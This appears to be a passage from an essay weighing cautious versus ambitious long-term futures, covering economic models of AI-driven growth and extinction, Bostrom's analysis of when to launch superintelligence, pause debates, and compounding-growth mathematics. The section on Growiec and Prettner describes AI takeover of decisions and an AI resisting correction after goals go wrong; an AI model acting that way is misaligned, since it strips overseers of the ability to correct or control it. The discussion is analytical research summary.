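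Either principle can require only so much caution. In *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, Mogensen (2024) reports Buchak's suggestion that caring five times as much about the worse half of outcomes as about the better half is close to the limit of reasonable caution. For a risk function of the form *p*ᵏ, this means an exponent of about 2.6. On a linear view, favoring the safe option requires an exponent of at least 3.4, so even someone this cautious should choose the upside-focused option.

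Designers of AI agents face a version of this problem. Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish proxy agents, which copy their users' attitudes to risk, from tool agents, whose attitudes developers set or constrain. Copying the user's attitude is a reasonable default when only the user bears the risk, but a user can't accept a risk of extinction on behalf of everyone else.

Mogensen argues that respect for people's attitudes doesn't justify applying a cautious rule to total welfare. In his example, Afryea and Beom-seok both have the Allais preferences. One plan gives A to Afryea and D to Beom-seok, and the other gives B to Afryea and C to Beom-seok, with a single lottery ticket deciding both payouts. Each person prefers the first plan. Yet for every ticket, the two plans pay out the same sums and differ only in who receives which. Anyone who looks only at total welfare must therefore be indifferent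 between the plans, however cautious they are. So respecting the two people's attitudes means first working out how good each plan is for each person, then adding up the results.

This method fails when the choice affects who will exist. A person's risk-weighted expected welfare depends on how well off they would be in every possible outcome, and Mogensen argues that the concept makes no sense for someone who exists in only some outcomes. Nearly all the people in common-sense utopia would never live if humanity took the upside-focused path, so their risk-weighted expected welfare on that path is undefined. Pettigrew replies to this objection in *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023), describing it as a tension between Buchak's argument for the Risk Principle and the kind of utilitarianism that results from adding that principle.

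People alive today exist in every outcome, so their attitudes to risk can still count. They could reasonably object to a gamble that might kill them, but that objection is about their own lives and doesn't show that a moderate future is better for later generations.

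## Economic models of AI growth and catastrophe

Economists have long estimated how much consumption people will give up for a slightly lower risk of death. In several recent models, they apply such estimates to AI that could make everyone far richer or kill everyone. The results depend mostly on how quickly extra wealth stops improving a person's life and on whether AI would also make lives longer.

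### When to stop using the AI

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, considers an AI that raises everyone's consumption at a rate *g* for as long as people use it, and that has a probability *δ* of causing extinction in each year of use. Jones, an economist at Stanford, published the final version in 2024. After *T* years, consumption has grown from *c*₀ to *c*₀e^(*gT*), and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−*δT*). To keep the problem simple, all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and survivors then have the same consumption forever. Society should choose the *T* that maximises

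e^(−*δT*) × *u*(*c*₀e^(*gT*))

Here *u*(*c*) is the utility of a year of life with consumption *c*, and being dead has a utility of 0.

Using AI for one more year raises everyone's consumption by a fraction *g* but carries a probability *δ* of losing everything. The gain is worth the risk as long as *δ* × *v*(*c*) is less than *g*, where *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. People should stop when *v*(*c*) reaches *g*/*δ*. Population size and the discount rate don't affect this threshold, because they multiply the gain and the loss equally.

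Jones puts *v* at about 6 for the United States. Economists commonly value the life of a 40-year-old American at around $10 million, or $250,000 for each of 40 remaining years, which is about six times the average consumption of about $40,000. As people get richer, *v* rises because another dollar matters less and they have a better life to lose. How fast it rises depends on the coefficient of relative risk aversion, *γ*. If *γ* is 1 (log utility), each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. If *γ* is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. *γ* measures aversion to risk in goods, whereas the risk-weighted rules apply to value itself.

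With *g* = 10% and *δ* = 1%, people should use the AI until *v* reaches 10:

| Risk aversion (*γ*) | Years of use | Rise in consumption | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

Under log utility, *v* rises by 1 whenever consumption grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7, so going from 6 to 10 requires consumption to grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. When *γ* is 2 and today's consumption is set to 1, *v* equals 7*c* − 1, so it reaches 10 when *c* is 11/7, or about 1.57.

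If *δ* is 2%, *g*/*δ* is only 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so people should not use the AI, whichever of the three coefficients is right. They should use it only if the annual risk is below about 1.7%. Jones made up the figures of 1% and 2% for illustration, and nobody can measure the true risk precisely enough to tell them apart. Log utility is therefore of little practical use here, since the best choice under it could be either 40 years of AI use or none. With *γ* at 2 the result varies less, from a few years to none.

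The model also predicts that rich and poor people will disagree about how much risk to accept. If *γ* is 2, someone with half the average American's consumption has a *v* of only 2.5. Even at an annual extinction risk of 2%, that person would gain from using AI for about five years, despite a 10% chance of extinction over that period.

When *γ* is above 1, the utility one person can get from consumption in a year has a ceiling. This doesn't imply that each additional person adds less value than the last. Someone who values additional happy people linearly can therefore accept Jones's figures for *γ* and still think common-sense utopia is far too small.

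### Infinite wealth and longer lives

In Jones's second model, people face the risk of extinction once, when they adopt the AI. Consumption then grows by 10% a year instead of 2%, or becomes infinite immediately. The model counts future generations but discounts their welfare. The table shows the highest risk of extinction worth accepting, with and without a halving of the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200:

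| Risk aversion (*γ*) | 10% growth | 10% growth, longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Infinite consumption justifies so little risk when *γ* is 2 because the average American already has six sevenths of the utility that consumption can provide. AI can add at most the last seventh, and ordinary growth would provide half of that anyway, after discounting. The remaining fourteenth is the 7.1% in the table.

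The prospect of longer lives weakens the case for caution because extra years of life don't lose value as they add up, the way extra consumption does. Wealth makes people more afraid to die, but it also makes an extra decade of life more valuable to them. In a simple case from Jones, the same number of people are born each year, all with the same yearly utility. Doubling their lifespan doubles total welfare, so without discounting, it is worth up to a 50% risk of extinction.

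Caring more about the future can favour the gamble if AI lengthens lives. With infinite consumption and *γ* at 2, lowering the discount rate from 1% to −0.45% (net of births) raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91% if AI halves the death rate. If lives stay the same length, the same change reduces the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%.

That 91% depends on two questionable assumptions. The model holds births per person constant, so a lower death rate permanently speeds up population growth, and much of the gain comes from additional people. If the number of births is fixed instead, the limit is 50%. The model also assumes that without AI the death rate would stay at 1% forever. Over the long periods that matter to someone with a low discount rate, ordinary medicine might achieve the same improvement. AI would then only bring that improvement forward, which justifies much less risk.

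### Extinction after an apparent success

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, allow for extinction long after AI seems to have succeeded. "p(doom)" is the informal name for the probability that AI causes human extinction or permanently disempowers humanity. They break it down into four probabilities:

- *p*₁: transformative AI arrives, which they define as machines doing every economically valuable task better than people.
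- *p*₂: if it arrives, it takes over the most important decisions.
- *p*₃: if it takes over, it is misaligned, meaning that its goals conflict with human flourishing.
- *p*₄: if its goals are good at first, it nevertheless resists correction when circumstances change or people discover a mistake.

Doom can follow from bad goals at the start or from good goals that nobody can correct:

p(doom) = *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄

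The best outcome, which they call cornucopia, requires an AI that takes over, has good goals and accepts correction. Three of their illustrative sets of probabilities give these results:

| *p*₁, *p*₂, *p*₃, *p*₄ | No transformative AI | AI without takeover | Cornucopia | Doom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 6% | 19% |
| 1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.5 | 0% | 70% | 11% | 20% |
| 1, 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0% | 20% | 65% | 15% |

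Doom is about equally likely in all three rows, but the chance of cornucopia ranges from 6% to 65%. Someone who knows only p(doom) therefore can't tell whether the gamble is worth taking.

Growiec and Prettner assume that explosive growth requires an AI takeover because human decision-makers would slow growth down. They set growth at 1.75% a year if people stay in charge, while a fully automated economy could eventually grow about as fast as computing power, which has historically grown 20–30% a year. This assumed need for a takeover creates much of the dilemma, because people would have far less reason to accept one if they could keep control and still get most of the growth.

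The scenarios differ in when and why extinction happens. An AI whose objective gives no weight to people might cause it at once. One that pursues too narrow a measure of human welfare might stop providing fresh water or breathable air once technology allows it to. The side effects of growth might build up unnoticed, or the AI might stop working after people have lost the ability to run the economy themselves.

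The discount rate determines how much a late extinction matters. Growiec and Prettner use rates between 0.2% and 5% a year. If each year is equally good, the time after year 50 accounts for 90% of the future's discounted value at the lowest rate but only 8% at the highest. At a high enough rate, a few decades of rapid growth can seem worth certain extinction afterwards.

The paper tests coefficients of risk aversion of 0.7, 1, 1.5 and 2. Most estimates from individual behaviour are above 1, where utility has a ceiling. In that range, a planner acting for humanity would pay a great deal to reduce even a small risk of doom, and might decline to develop the technology if the risk can't be eliminated. Only unbounded utility reverses this result, and even then the planner would pay large sums for safety, so safety spending is worthwhile whether or not the technology is worth developing.

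Both papers infer attitudes to extinction from attitudes to consumption. Growiec and Prettner concede that a person's wish to smooth spending over time may reveal little about how much extinction risk humanity should accept. They also note that a few political or company leaders, possibly with unusually low risk aversion, may make the decision for everyone.

Permanent harm can be a reason to wait even when adopting a technology now has a positive expected value. According to Jones's summary, *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, a 2023 paper by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, shows that delay can be optimal for a technology with large costs and benefits if the costs are partly irreversible. For example, suppose a technology is equally likely to bring a gain of 10 a year or a loss of 8 a year for two years, and everyone learns which after the first year. Waiting until then has an expected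 value of 5. Adopting now has an expected value of 6 if people can abandon the technology later, so they should go ahead, but only 2 if they can't, so they should wait.

Extinction is irreversible, but this argument for delay works only if people learn something by waiting. If the danger becomes visible only after adoption, delay alone doesn't help.

### Risky surgery

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, to operating on a patient who will otherwise die. The paper considers only the interests of people who already exist, who have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom supposes that a successful superintelligence would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, or a life expectancy of 1,400 years.

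If launching superintelligence kills everyone with probability *x*, it increases life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below 97.1%. If later life were also twice as good as life today, the limit would be 98.6%. Radical life extension accounts for most of the high limit. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

People can also wait while researchers make the technology safer. Let *m*₀ be today's death rate (1/40), *m*₁ the death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *r* the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. Bostrom's formula implies that people should launch once the risk has fallen to

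(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

If the risk falls by 10% a year, people should launch when it reaches about 19%. At that point, another year of research would cut the risk by about 2 percentage points, but about 2.5% of people would die during that year, most of whom a launch would have saved. If the risk halves each year, people should wait until it is about 3%. If it falls by only 1% a year, they should launch at 69%, because making a launch much safer would take longer than most of them will live.

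The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* show how the best delay changes as Bostrom adds further assumptions:

| | Risk 20%, falling 10% a year | Risk 50%, falling 10% a year | Risk 80%, falling 10% a year | Risk 50%, falling 1% a year | Risk 80%, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy only | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | none | 14.3 years |
| Adding a 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years | 29.1 years | 75.8 years |
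| Also making later life twice as good | none | 6.7 years | 11.1 years | none | 27.1 years |
| Also adding concave utility | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years | 4.4 years | 31.7 years |

Discounting matters most. At 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth less than twice as much as one of 40 years, so the highest acceptable risk of catastrophe from an immediate launch falls from 97% to about 44%. The 97% figure therefore holds only if people care as much about their lives a thousand years from now as about next year.

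Concave utility, where each further year of life adds less than the one before, has a smaller effect. Bostrom uses a coefficient of 0.26, taken from research on how people value ordinary lifespans. With that coefficient, a person would refuse a coin toss between immediate death and twice their remaining life, but would accept one for three times as much. Someone with 40 years left would refuse a coin toss between immediate death and 1,400 years only if their coefficient were above 0.8. People in the straw polls reported in *Beyond Existential Risk* generally refused an even more generous bet. If their answers are a better guide to how people value very long lives than the research on ordinary lifespans, Bostrom's coefficient is much too low.

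Even with concave utility, the risk at launch is substantial. In the three columns where risk falls by 10% a year, the optimal launch risk in the model is between 18% and 21%.

### Speed first, then a pause

Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then 25% a year for a year, and more slowly after that. The risk nearly halves in the first 16 months. The best pause is about 1.3 years, whether the risk was 20% or 50% when the system became available.

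If researchers can learn so much more from the real system, it makes sense to build it sooner and then pause, a policy Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose the system would normally take another five years to build, during which the risk falls by 5% a year from 20%. If society could skip those years, the best policy in the model would be to do so and then pause for 1.3 years.

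The recommendation depends on the assumed burst of progress, for which Bostrom gives reasons but no measurements. It also requires that people can study the finished system without losing control of it, and that developers will stop once they have something so valuable.

Bostrom also models tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. It is then better to launch early after repeated passes and wait after failures than to fix a launch date in advance. In one scenario, testing raises the average delay from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another, testing shortens the average delay by two years.

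Better medicine would strengthen the case for waiting, because existing people have less reason to gamble on superintelligence if a moderate future also offers them much longer lives. Suppose the system is finished but not yet deployed, and its risk is 50%. If other advances lowered the death rate to the level expected from superintelligence, the best pause would rise from 1.3 to 6.3 years, or to about 15 years with a discount rate of 1.5%.

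### Who has most to gain from haste

The best launch date differs between people. By Bostrom's formula, if the risk falls by 10% a year, people with 10 years left to live should want a launch once the risk is below 48%, while people with 70 years left should wait until it is about 11%. The best date is also earlier for people who are poor or in pain, because they have less to lose and more to gain.

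Prioritarians, who give extra weight to benefits for the worst-off, will therefore usually favour an earlier launch than people who weigh everyone's interests equally. Bostrom considers an exception, the "full cup" view, on which dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living much longer adds little. On this view the old have already had most of what life can offer, and a reckless launch could deprive the young of it, so the best date is much later.

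Bostrom rejects the full cup view because people may associate old age with illness and loneliness, which superintelligence could remove. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health. This shows that very old people value their lives, but not that they would risk their grandchildren's lives to live longer.

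### Is the cautious path risky too?

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and Bostrom is right that waiting leaves them to die. But the comparison with surgery doesn't apply to humanity as a whole, which, unlike a dying patient, continues because new people replace those who die. For civilisation's survival, the relevant danger of waiting is extinction from other causes, and that risk is probably much lower than 2.5% a year.

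Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, compares these background risks with the one-off risk of the transition to advanced AI. Society should keep waiting while each extra year raises the chance of a safe transition by a larger percentage than the annual background risk. Suppose that AI risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. A delay of 8 months then maximizes existing people's life expectancy. Maximizing humanity's chance of survival requires a delay of about 29 years if background risk is 0.1% a year, by which time AI risk is below 1%, or about 8 years if background risk is 1% a year.

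Even when the cautious path is much safer for civilisation, about 1.8 billion people would die during a 29-year delay at today's death rate. This makes the choice hard for someone who cares about both existing people and humanity's survival.

Binder was surprised by how easily risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Selfish actors should accept higher risks because they count their own deaths as one of the harms of waiting. Binder therefore warns that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk, presumably because such actors could deploy their systems sooner in response.

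### Objections to Bostrom's calculation

The most obvious objection to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is that it leaves out future generations, who were central to Bostrom's own case for putting safety before speed in *Astronomical Waste*. In a discussion of the paper on LessWrong, a forum for debates about rationality and AI, he replied that he wouldn't endorse the restriction to existing people all things considered, but defended it as one component of a more plausible view, or one party in a moral parliament. On that view, the paper's 97% limit isn't decisive by itself, because delegates for future generations would have a strong interest in delay.

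Another reader objected that the same limit would permit killing 97% of people to extend the lives of the remaining 3%. A footnote in the paper supports this comparison by allowing "doom" to mean the expected fraction of the population that dies. In a population of eight billion, this would kill about 7.8 billion people and leave 240 million with very long lives. Expected years of life are the same whether 97% of people are certain to die or everyone faces a 97% chance of extinction.

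These cases are a side-by-side mixture and a probability mixture of the same outcomes, so adding up life-years can't distinguish them. Most people would find the killing monstrous, but anyone who cares even slightly about future generations has a reason to think the gamble worse, because the survivors of the killing could have descendants. Jones acknowledges a similar limitation in his model, which treats the death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance of extinction.

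Bostrom answered that the 97% figure concerns only when a launch would raise life expectancy, not when it would be acceptable. He added that deliberately killing people may differ morally from allowing technology to advance, and that it would produce extreme inequality. These distinctions are reasonable, but they rely on considerations outside the formula, so the objection holds against any use of the limit as a guide to policy.

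*Nick Bostrom Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a short commentary on LessWrong, adds that the paper underrates how much people care about the survival of the species and ignores fates worse than extinction. Including such fates can greatly lower the acceptable risk of extinction. If a launch also had a 10% chance of giving everyone 1,400 years as bad as the 1,400 years after a successful launch would be good, the highest acceptable risk would fall from 97% to 77%.

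The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström is more hostile. In *Full speed ahead!*, he argues that Bostrom can't escape responsibility by calling the analysis partial, because researchers choose what to publish now and what to leave for later. He thinks most people would be appalled by the offer of a thousand-year life if it came with even a 1% risk of an AI catastrophe. He cites no survey, so this is a guess about public opinion. But Bostrom also offers no direct evidence that people would accept the far larger risks in his tables.

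Häggström mainly objects that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. Requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, so Häggström proposes requiring the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. This would prevent a few people from gambling with everyone's lives. But it wouldn't resolve the conflict between young and old, because a majority with decades left to live could vote for a delay that many dying people would refuse.

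### The dispute over pace in 2026

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take the most cautious position in this dispute. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a global ban on advanced AI, on the computing infrastructure it needs and on research into better algorithms. They regard disaster as almost certain. If they are right and safety work makes any progress, few of the models above would count against such a ban.

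Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, described many of the dangers in his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. Häggström read Amodei as insisting in the essay that pushing ahead was the only option, and accused both him and Bostrom of arguing for acceleration. In September, however, Amodei called for a slowdown that would give an extra year or two.

In Bostrom's simplest model, a two-year delay that starts with a risk of 20% is worthwhile for existing people if it lowers the risk below about 16%. If the goal is humanity's survival and background risks are 0.1% a year, a reduction of less than 0.2 percentage points is enough to justify the same delay. Anyone who gives even moderate weight to future generations should therefore welcome an extra year or two if it allows any substantial safety work. Those who consider only existing people need evidence that the work will go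 quickly, and it is more likely to do so if the delay comes after the most capable systems exist.

Bostrom objects mainly to the ways a delay could go wrong, and less to delay itself. A pause that comes too early could discredit a later and more useful one. Development might move to military programmes or less cooperative countries. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, making progress more abrupt when it resumes. Enforcing a ban could require a dangerous concentration of power. A temporary measure might also become permanent, a possibility that matters most on a linear view.

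He thinks a leading company that uses its lead to pause creates fewer of these dangers, because the pause ends when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that any company's current lead is only a few months, so no company could pause for a year or two on its own. If American and Chinese projects were equally advanced, he suggests, both sides could suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest AI centres were idle.

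## Compounding growth and diversification

In the economic models, the downside of a risky technology is a chance of death or extinction. But when gains and losses multiply over many rounds, even ordinary fluctuations lower the growth that a person or society can realistically expect, whatever their attitude to risk.

*The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (Peters and Adamou, 2018) illustrates this with a coin toss. Each round, a gambler's wealth grows by 50% on heads and shrinks by 40% on tails. The average result is (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05 times the starting wealth, a gain of 5%. But one head and one tail, in either order, multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. A gambler who gets equal numbers of each therefore loses 10% every two rounds, or about 5% a round.

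After 100 rounds, the average wealth across all possible sequences is about 131 times the starting amount, but a gambler with 50 heads and 50 tails has only 0.5% of the starting amount left. About 86% of gamblers have lost money. More than half of the average comes from the roughly 1 in 60,000 gamblers who get at least 71 heads.

A simple approximation gives the cost of the spread:

typical growth ≈ average growth − ½ × variance

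It follows from the logarithm, which turns multiplication into addition. For a small return *x*, ln(1 + *x*) is close to *x* − *x*²/2, and the average of *x*² is roughly the variance. In the coin toss, each result lies 0.45 from the average, so the variance is about 0.20. Subtracting half of that, about 0.10, from the average return of 0.05 gives about −0.05.

How much the spread in outcomes slows growth depends on how one round affects the next. *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (Peters and Gell-Mann, 2014) compares this game to one where the gambler wins 50 cents or loses 40 cents each round, however rich or poor they are. Their wealth then tends to grow by 5 cents a round, and the spread doesn't slow it down. A society faces the first kind of game if its losses destroy the means of further growth, as a war does when it kills scientists and wrecks factories.

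### Spreading the risk

The gambler can reduce the cost by dividing their wealth equally between several independent coins, pooling the results after each round, and dividing them equally again:

| Number of coins | Typical growth factor per round | Typical wealth after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1.02 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 1.04 | 51 |

The average growth factor is 1.05 in every row. Samuelson (1967) observes in *General Proof That Diversification Pays* that dividing a fixed sum equally among independent and identical investments leaves the average gain unchanged and minimises the variance. With *n* coins, the variance is 1/*n* of what it is with one, so the typical loss nearly disappears with two coins and becomes a gain with three.

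Rebalancing is essential. If the gambler divided the money once and then left each coin's share alone, every share would still typically shrink by 5% a round. The extra growth comes from moving money out of coins that have just won and into coins that have just lost.

Separate people can do the same by sharing. In an earlier paper, *An evolutionary advantage of cooperation* (2015), Peters and Adamou propose that this explains why cooperation is so common in nature. Sharing means giving something up, but individuals who keep pooling their resources outgrow similar individuals who don't. Between countries or political groups, sharing would require the winners of each round to hand over part of their gains, which is much harder to arrange than moving money between coins.

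### Ventures that fail together

Few real ventures are independent. If each has variance *σ*² and every pair has correlation *ρ*, the variance of their average is

*σ*²(1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*)*ρ*)

As *n* grows, the first term approaches zero and the second approaches *ρ*. With a correlation of 0.5, the variance can't fall below half that of a single venture. A gambler with a thousand such coins does about as well as one with two independent coins, and their wealth typically doesn't grow. With a correlation of 0.1, no number of coins is better than ten independent ones.

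Shared AI models or infrastructure could create this kind of correlation between otherwise very different societies. Suppose ten countries have their own laws and cultures but run their banks, power grids and laboratories on copies of one AI model. A flaw in the model, or an attack on the data centres it runs on, could then harm all ten at once.

The formula can understate this danger. Suppose each of the ten countries has a 1% chance of collapse in a given year. If these risks are independent, the chance that all ten collapse is 1 in 10²⁰. If a tenth of each country's risk instead comes from a flaw they all share, the correlation is only about 0.1 and the variance of the average roughly doubles, but the chance that all ten collapse rises to about 1 in 1,000. A low correlation in ordinary years is weak evidence that some countries would survive a disaster.

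Diversification also reduces risk only if each failure stays local. If ten groups each build a technology with an independent 1% chance of killing everyone, the total chance is nearly 10%, so dividing the work among more groups adds to the risk.

### Bet-hedging and the Kelly criterion

Biologists use the term bet-hedging for traits that make reproductive success less variable but lower on average. The classic example is delayed germination in annual plants. *A new long-term measure of sustainable growth under uncertainty* explains that a plant whose seeds all germinate at once does best in the short term, but one that also produces dormant seeds can avoid extinction in a drought. *Predicting evolutionarily stable strategies from functional responses of Sonoran Desert annuals* reports that researchers have clearly demonstrated this strategy in desert plants.

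Suppose good years and droughts are equally likely. A seed that germinates leaves four seeds in a good year and none in a drought, while a dormant seed always survives. If every seed germinates, the average growth factor is 2, but the first drought wipes out the population. Typical growth is highest when a third of the seeds germinate each year. The population then doubles in a good year and shrinks by a third in a drought, so it typically grows by about 15% a year.

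Bacteria do something similar. When an antibiotic kills most of a culture, a small fraction of dormant cells, called persisters, usually survives and regrows the population after the drug is gone. *Population Dynamics of Bacterial Persistence* reports two findings that distinguish this from genetic resistance. The regrown culture is as vulnerable as before, apart from a new small fraction of persisters. Single-cell observations also show that cells switch randomly between dormant and growing states, and that persisters exist before the antibiotic arrives. This protection slows the population's growth when there is no antibiotic, because dormant cells don't multiply.

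John Kelly found the same rule for gamblers in 1956. As *The Kelly Criterion*, an online introduction, explains, he studied a series of bets and concluded that a gambler should maximise the expected logarithm of wealth. If a bet wins *b* times the stake with probability *p* and otherwise loses the stake, the gambler should bet this fraction of their wealth each time:

*p* − (1 − *p*)/*b*

The seeds are such a bet, with *p* = ½ and *b* = 3, so the best fraction to stake is again a third. In the original coin toss, where tails loses only 40% of the stake, the best fraction is a quarter, and wealth then typically grows by 0.6% a round. If the fraction is a half, wealth typically doesn't grow, and above a half it shrinks, so even a favourable gamble can be ruinous if the stakes are too large.

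### Samuelson's objection

The economist Paul Samuelson accepted Kelly's mathematics but not his advice. Over enough rounds, someone who follows the Kelly criterion will almost certainly end up richer than someone who follows a significantly different strategy. But the other strategy may still have higher expected utility, because it may win by an enormous amount on the rare occasions when it wins. In the coin toss, betting everything for 100 rounds multiplies the starting wealth by 131 on average, while the Kelly bet multiplies it by about 3.5. Samuelson concluded in *The Backward Art of Investing Money* that only people with logarithmic utility should try to maximise long-run growth.

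Eden, Samuelson and Steiner (2025), in *The Importance of Unlikely Events*, make this objection precise. (Their Samuelson is Larry, not Paul.) They show that over a long horizon, a person's expected utility depends almost entirely on sequences with one particular frequency of good and bad rounds. Which frequency it is depends on *γ*, the coefficient of relative risk aversion from the economic models. For someone who bets everything on each toss, their formulas give:

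| Risk aversion (*γ*) | Share of heads in the sequences that matter most | Certain change per round that is just as good |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (linear utility) | 71% | +5% |
| 1 (log utility) | 50% | −5% |
| 2 | 29% | −14% |

Sequences with 71% or 29% heads become vanishingly rare as the number of rounds grows, but they still determine what these people should choose. The typical sequence determines the choice only under log utility. Eden and colleagues also find that extremes are less rare when good and bad rounds tend to come in runs, even if the typical sequence stays the same. They don't take a position on whether it is reasonable to base a choice on such unlikely events.

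For someone with a linear view (the first row of the table), only the average counts, and spreading a risk between independent ventures makes the future no better. Compounding therefore gives them no reason to prefer a moderate future. On a bounded view, a 1 in 60,000 chance of enormous wealth can add at most 1/60,000 of the maximum value, so the far more common losses matter much more.

Physical limits bring the two views closer together. *Cooperation dynamics in the networked geometric Brownian motion* (2019) warns that models of unlimited multiplicative growth are unreliable where resources or space run out. If the gambler's final wealth can't exceed 1,000 times the starting amount, the average after 100 rounds falls from 131 times the starting amount to about 9 times. For a civilisation, though, the limit may be as high as 10²² star systems.

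*On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance with the Geometric Mean Strategy* finds that the long run can be "quite long" for risky investments, including many business ventures. After 100 tosses, about 14% of those who bet everything are still ahead. If each toss represents a decade of economic growth, a society that bets everything could still be ahead after a thousand years through luck.

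### The ergodicity economists' reply

Peters and his colleagues call their approach ergodicity economics. They call a quantity ergodic if its average over many parallel cases equals its average over time for a single case. Wealth in the coin toss isn't ergodic, since average wealth across gamblers grows 5% a round while almost every individual eventually loses. Peters and Adamou argue that expected utility is an average over imagined worlds, only one of which will happen, so people have no reason to maximise it unless it matches what they will experience over time. On this account, logarithmic utility needn't reflect a taste for safety, because a cautious person may simply have noticed that gains and losses multiply.

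The reply explains why an individual might turn down the coin toss, but it doesn't refute Samuelson. A person with linear utility can agree that they will almost certainly lose and still think the small chance of vast wealth is worth it. The four conditions behind expected value concern preferences between gambles, and none requires anyone to play a gamble more than once.

The approach also fits poorly with the choice between the safety-focused and upside-focused options. Peters and Gell-Mann concede that their methods offer little insight into one-shot gambles. They consider such gambles unrealistic because what people win or lose affects what they can do next, except in cases like a player who bets on a coin toss and then drops dead. Extinction is very close to that exception. Repetition would matter, however, if a near-best future required humanity to win several gambles in a row. If there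 were five independent gambles, each with the upside-focused option's 70% chance of success, the chance of winning all five would be 17%.

Toda (2023) goes further, arguing in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience* that the approach has produced few testable implications. That seems too harsh, since the approach predicts that people will become more cautious when gains and losses compound. *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (2019) reports an experiment that found this, with risk aversion close to the level that maximises long-run growth. But the experiment doesn't answer Samuelson's objection, which concerns how people should choose rather than how they do.

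### Protopia

A popular argument for moderate futures relies on compounding without any of this mathematics. In *The Technium*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2014), who is not the Kelly of the Kelly criterion, calls himself a "protopian" because he expects the world to get slightly better every year. He thinks each new technology creates almost as many problems as it solves, but is a net good because it also gives people a choice they didn't have before. For example, a stone hammer lets people choose between using it to kill someone and using it to build a house.

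In a later essay, Kelly suggests that the world improves by 1% or 2% a year, even though 49% of it may be bad at any time. He considers utopia impossible, because solving problems creates new ones, and undesirable, because one person's utopia would be another's prison. An annual gain of 1% compounds to a factor of 2.7 in a century and about 21,000 in a thousand years.

This attractive picture of steady progress combines the claim that the world is 51% good with the separate claim that it improves by 1% a year. If everything grows by 1% a year and the proportions stay the same, the harms double about every 70 years along with the benefits. Someone who gives extra weight to suffering could think such a world gets worse every year. Kelly's argument also treats every new choice as good in itself, which is hard to accept when the choice allows a few people to kill everyone else.

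Compounding can make up for a partial loss, though slowly. At 1% annual growth, a society that loses half of what it has needs 70 years to recover, and one that loses 90% needs about 230. Compounding can't make up for a total loss, because nothing is left to grow. Kelly acknowledges that protopia "only works if the compounding is not interrupted", and he wants institutions that prevent nuclear war and track asteroids. He also expects AI to create the greatest problems humanity has ever had.

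A final catastrophe would not cancel the good lives that came before it. But if the value of each year grows by 1%, the next 70 years are worth about as much as all the years before them, so an early end would lose nearly all the value that was possible. Protopia therefore depends on avoiding unrecoverable losses, which small annual gains don't prevent by themselves.

If nothing interrupts it, protopia may not stay moderate. At 1% a year, value would grow by a factor of 10²² in about 5,100 years, and 10²² is roughly the number of stars within reach. Growth would have to slow long before then, since light takes far longer than that to cross the Milky Way. Still, steady growth avoids the linear objection that common-sense utopia stays too small.

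### When variance helps

Variation in outcomes is useful when people can keep the best result and discard the rest. Suppose three teams each design a medicine that will score 1.5 or 0.6, with equal chance, and every hospital adopts the best one. The adopted medicine scores 1.5 unless all three teams do badly, so its average score is 1.39. If each design were instead certain to score 1.05, the average of 1.5 and 0.6, the best would also score 1.05. This is a reason for a society to try many different approaches, provided it can recognise the best one and the failures do little damage.

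A wider spread of outcomes also helps when people can abandon failures early, which is why it was worth adopting a reversible technology without waiting. Suppose a city tries a policy that is equally likely to be good, gaining 0.5 every year, or bad, losing 0.4 every year. If the city keeps a good policy for ten years and drops a bad one after the first year, the expected total is 2.3, compared with 0.5 for a policy that gains 0.05 every year. Widening the spread to a gain of 1 or a loss of 0.9 keeps the first-year average at 0.05 but raises the expected total to 4.55.

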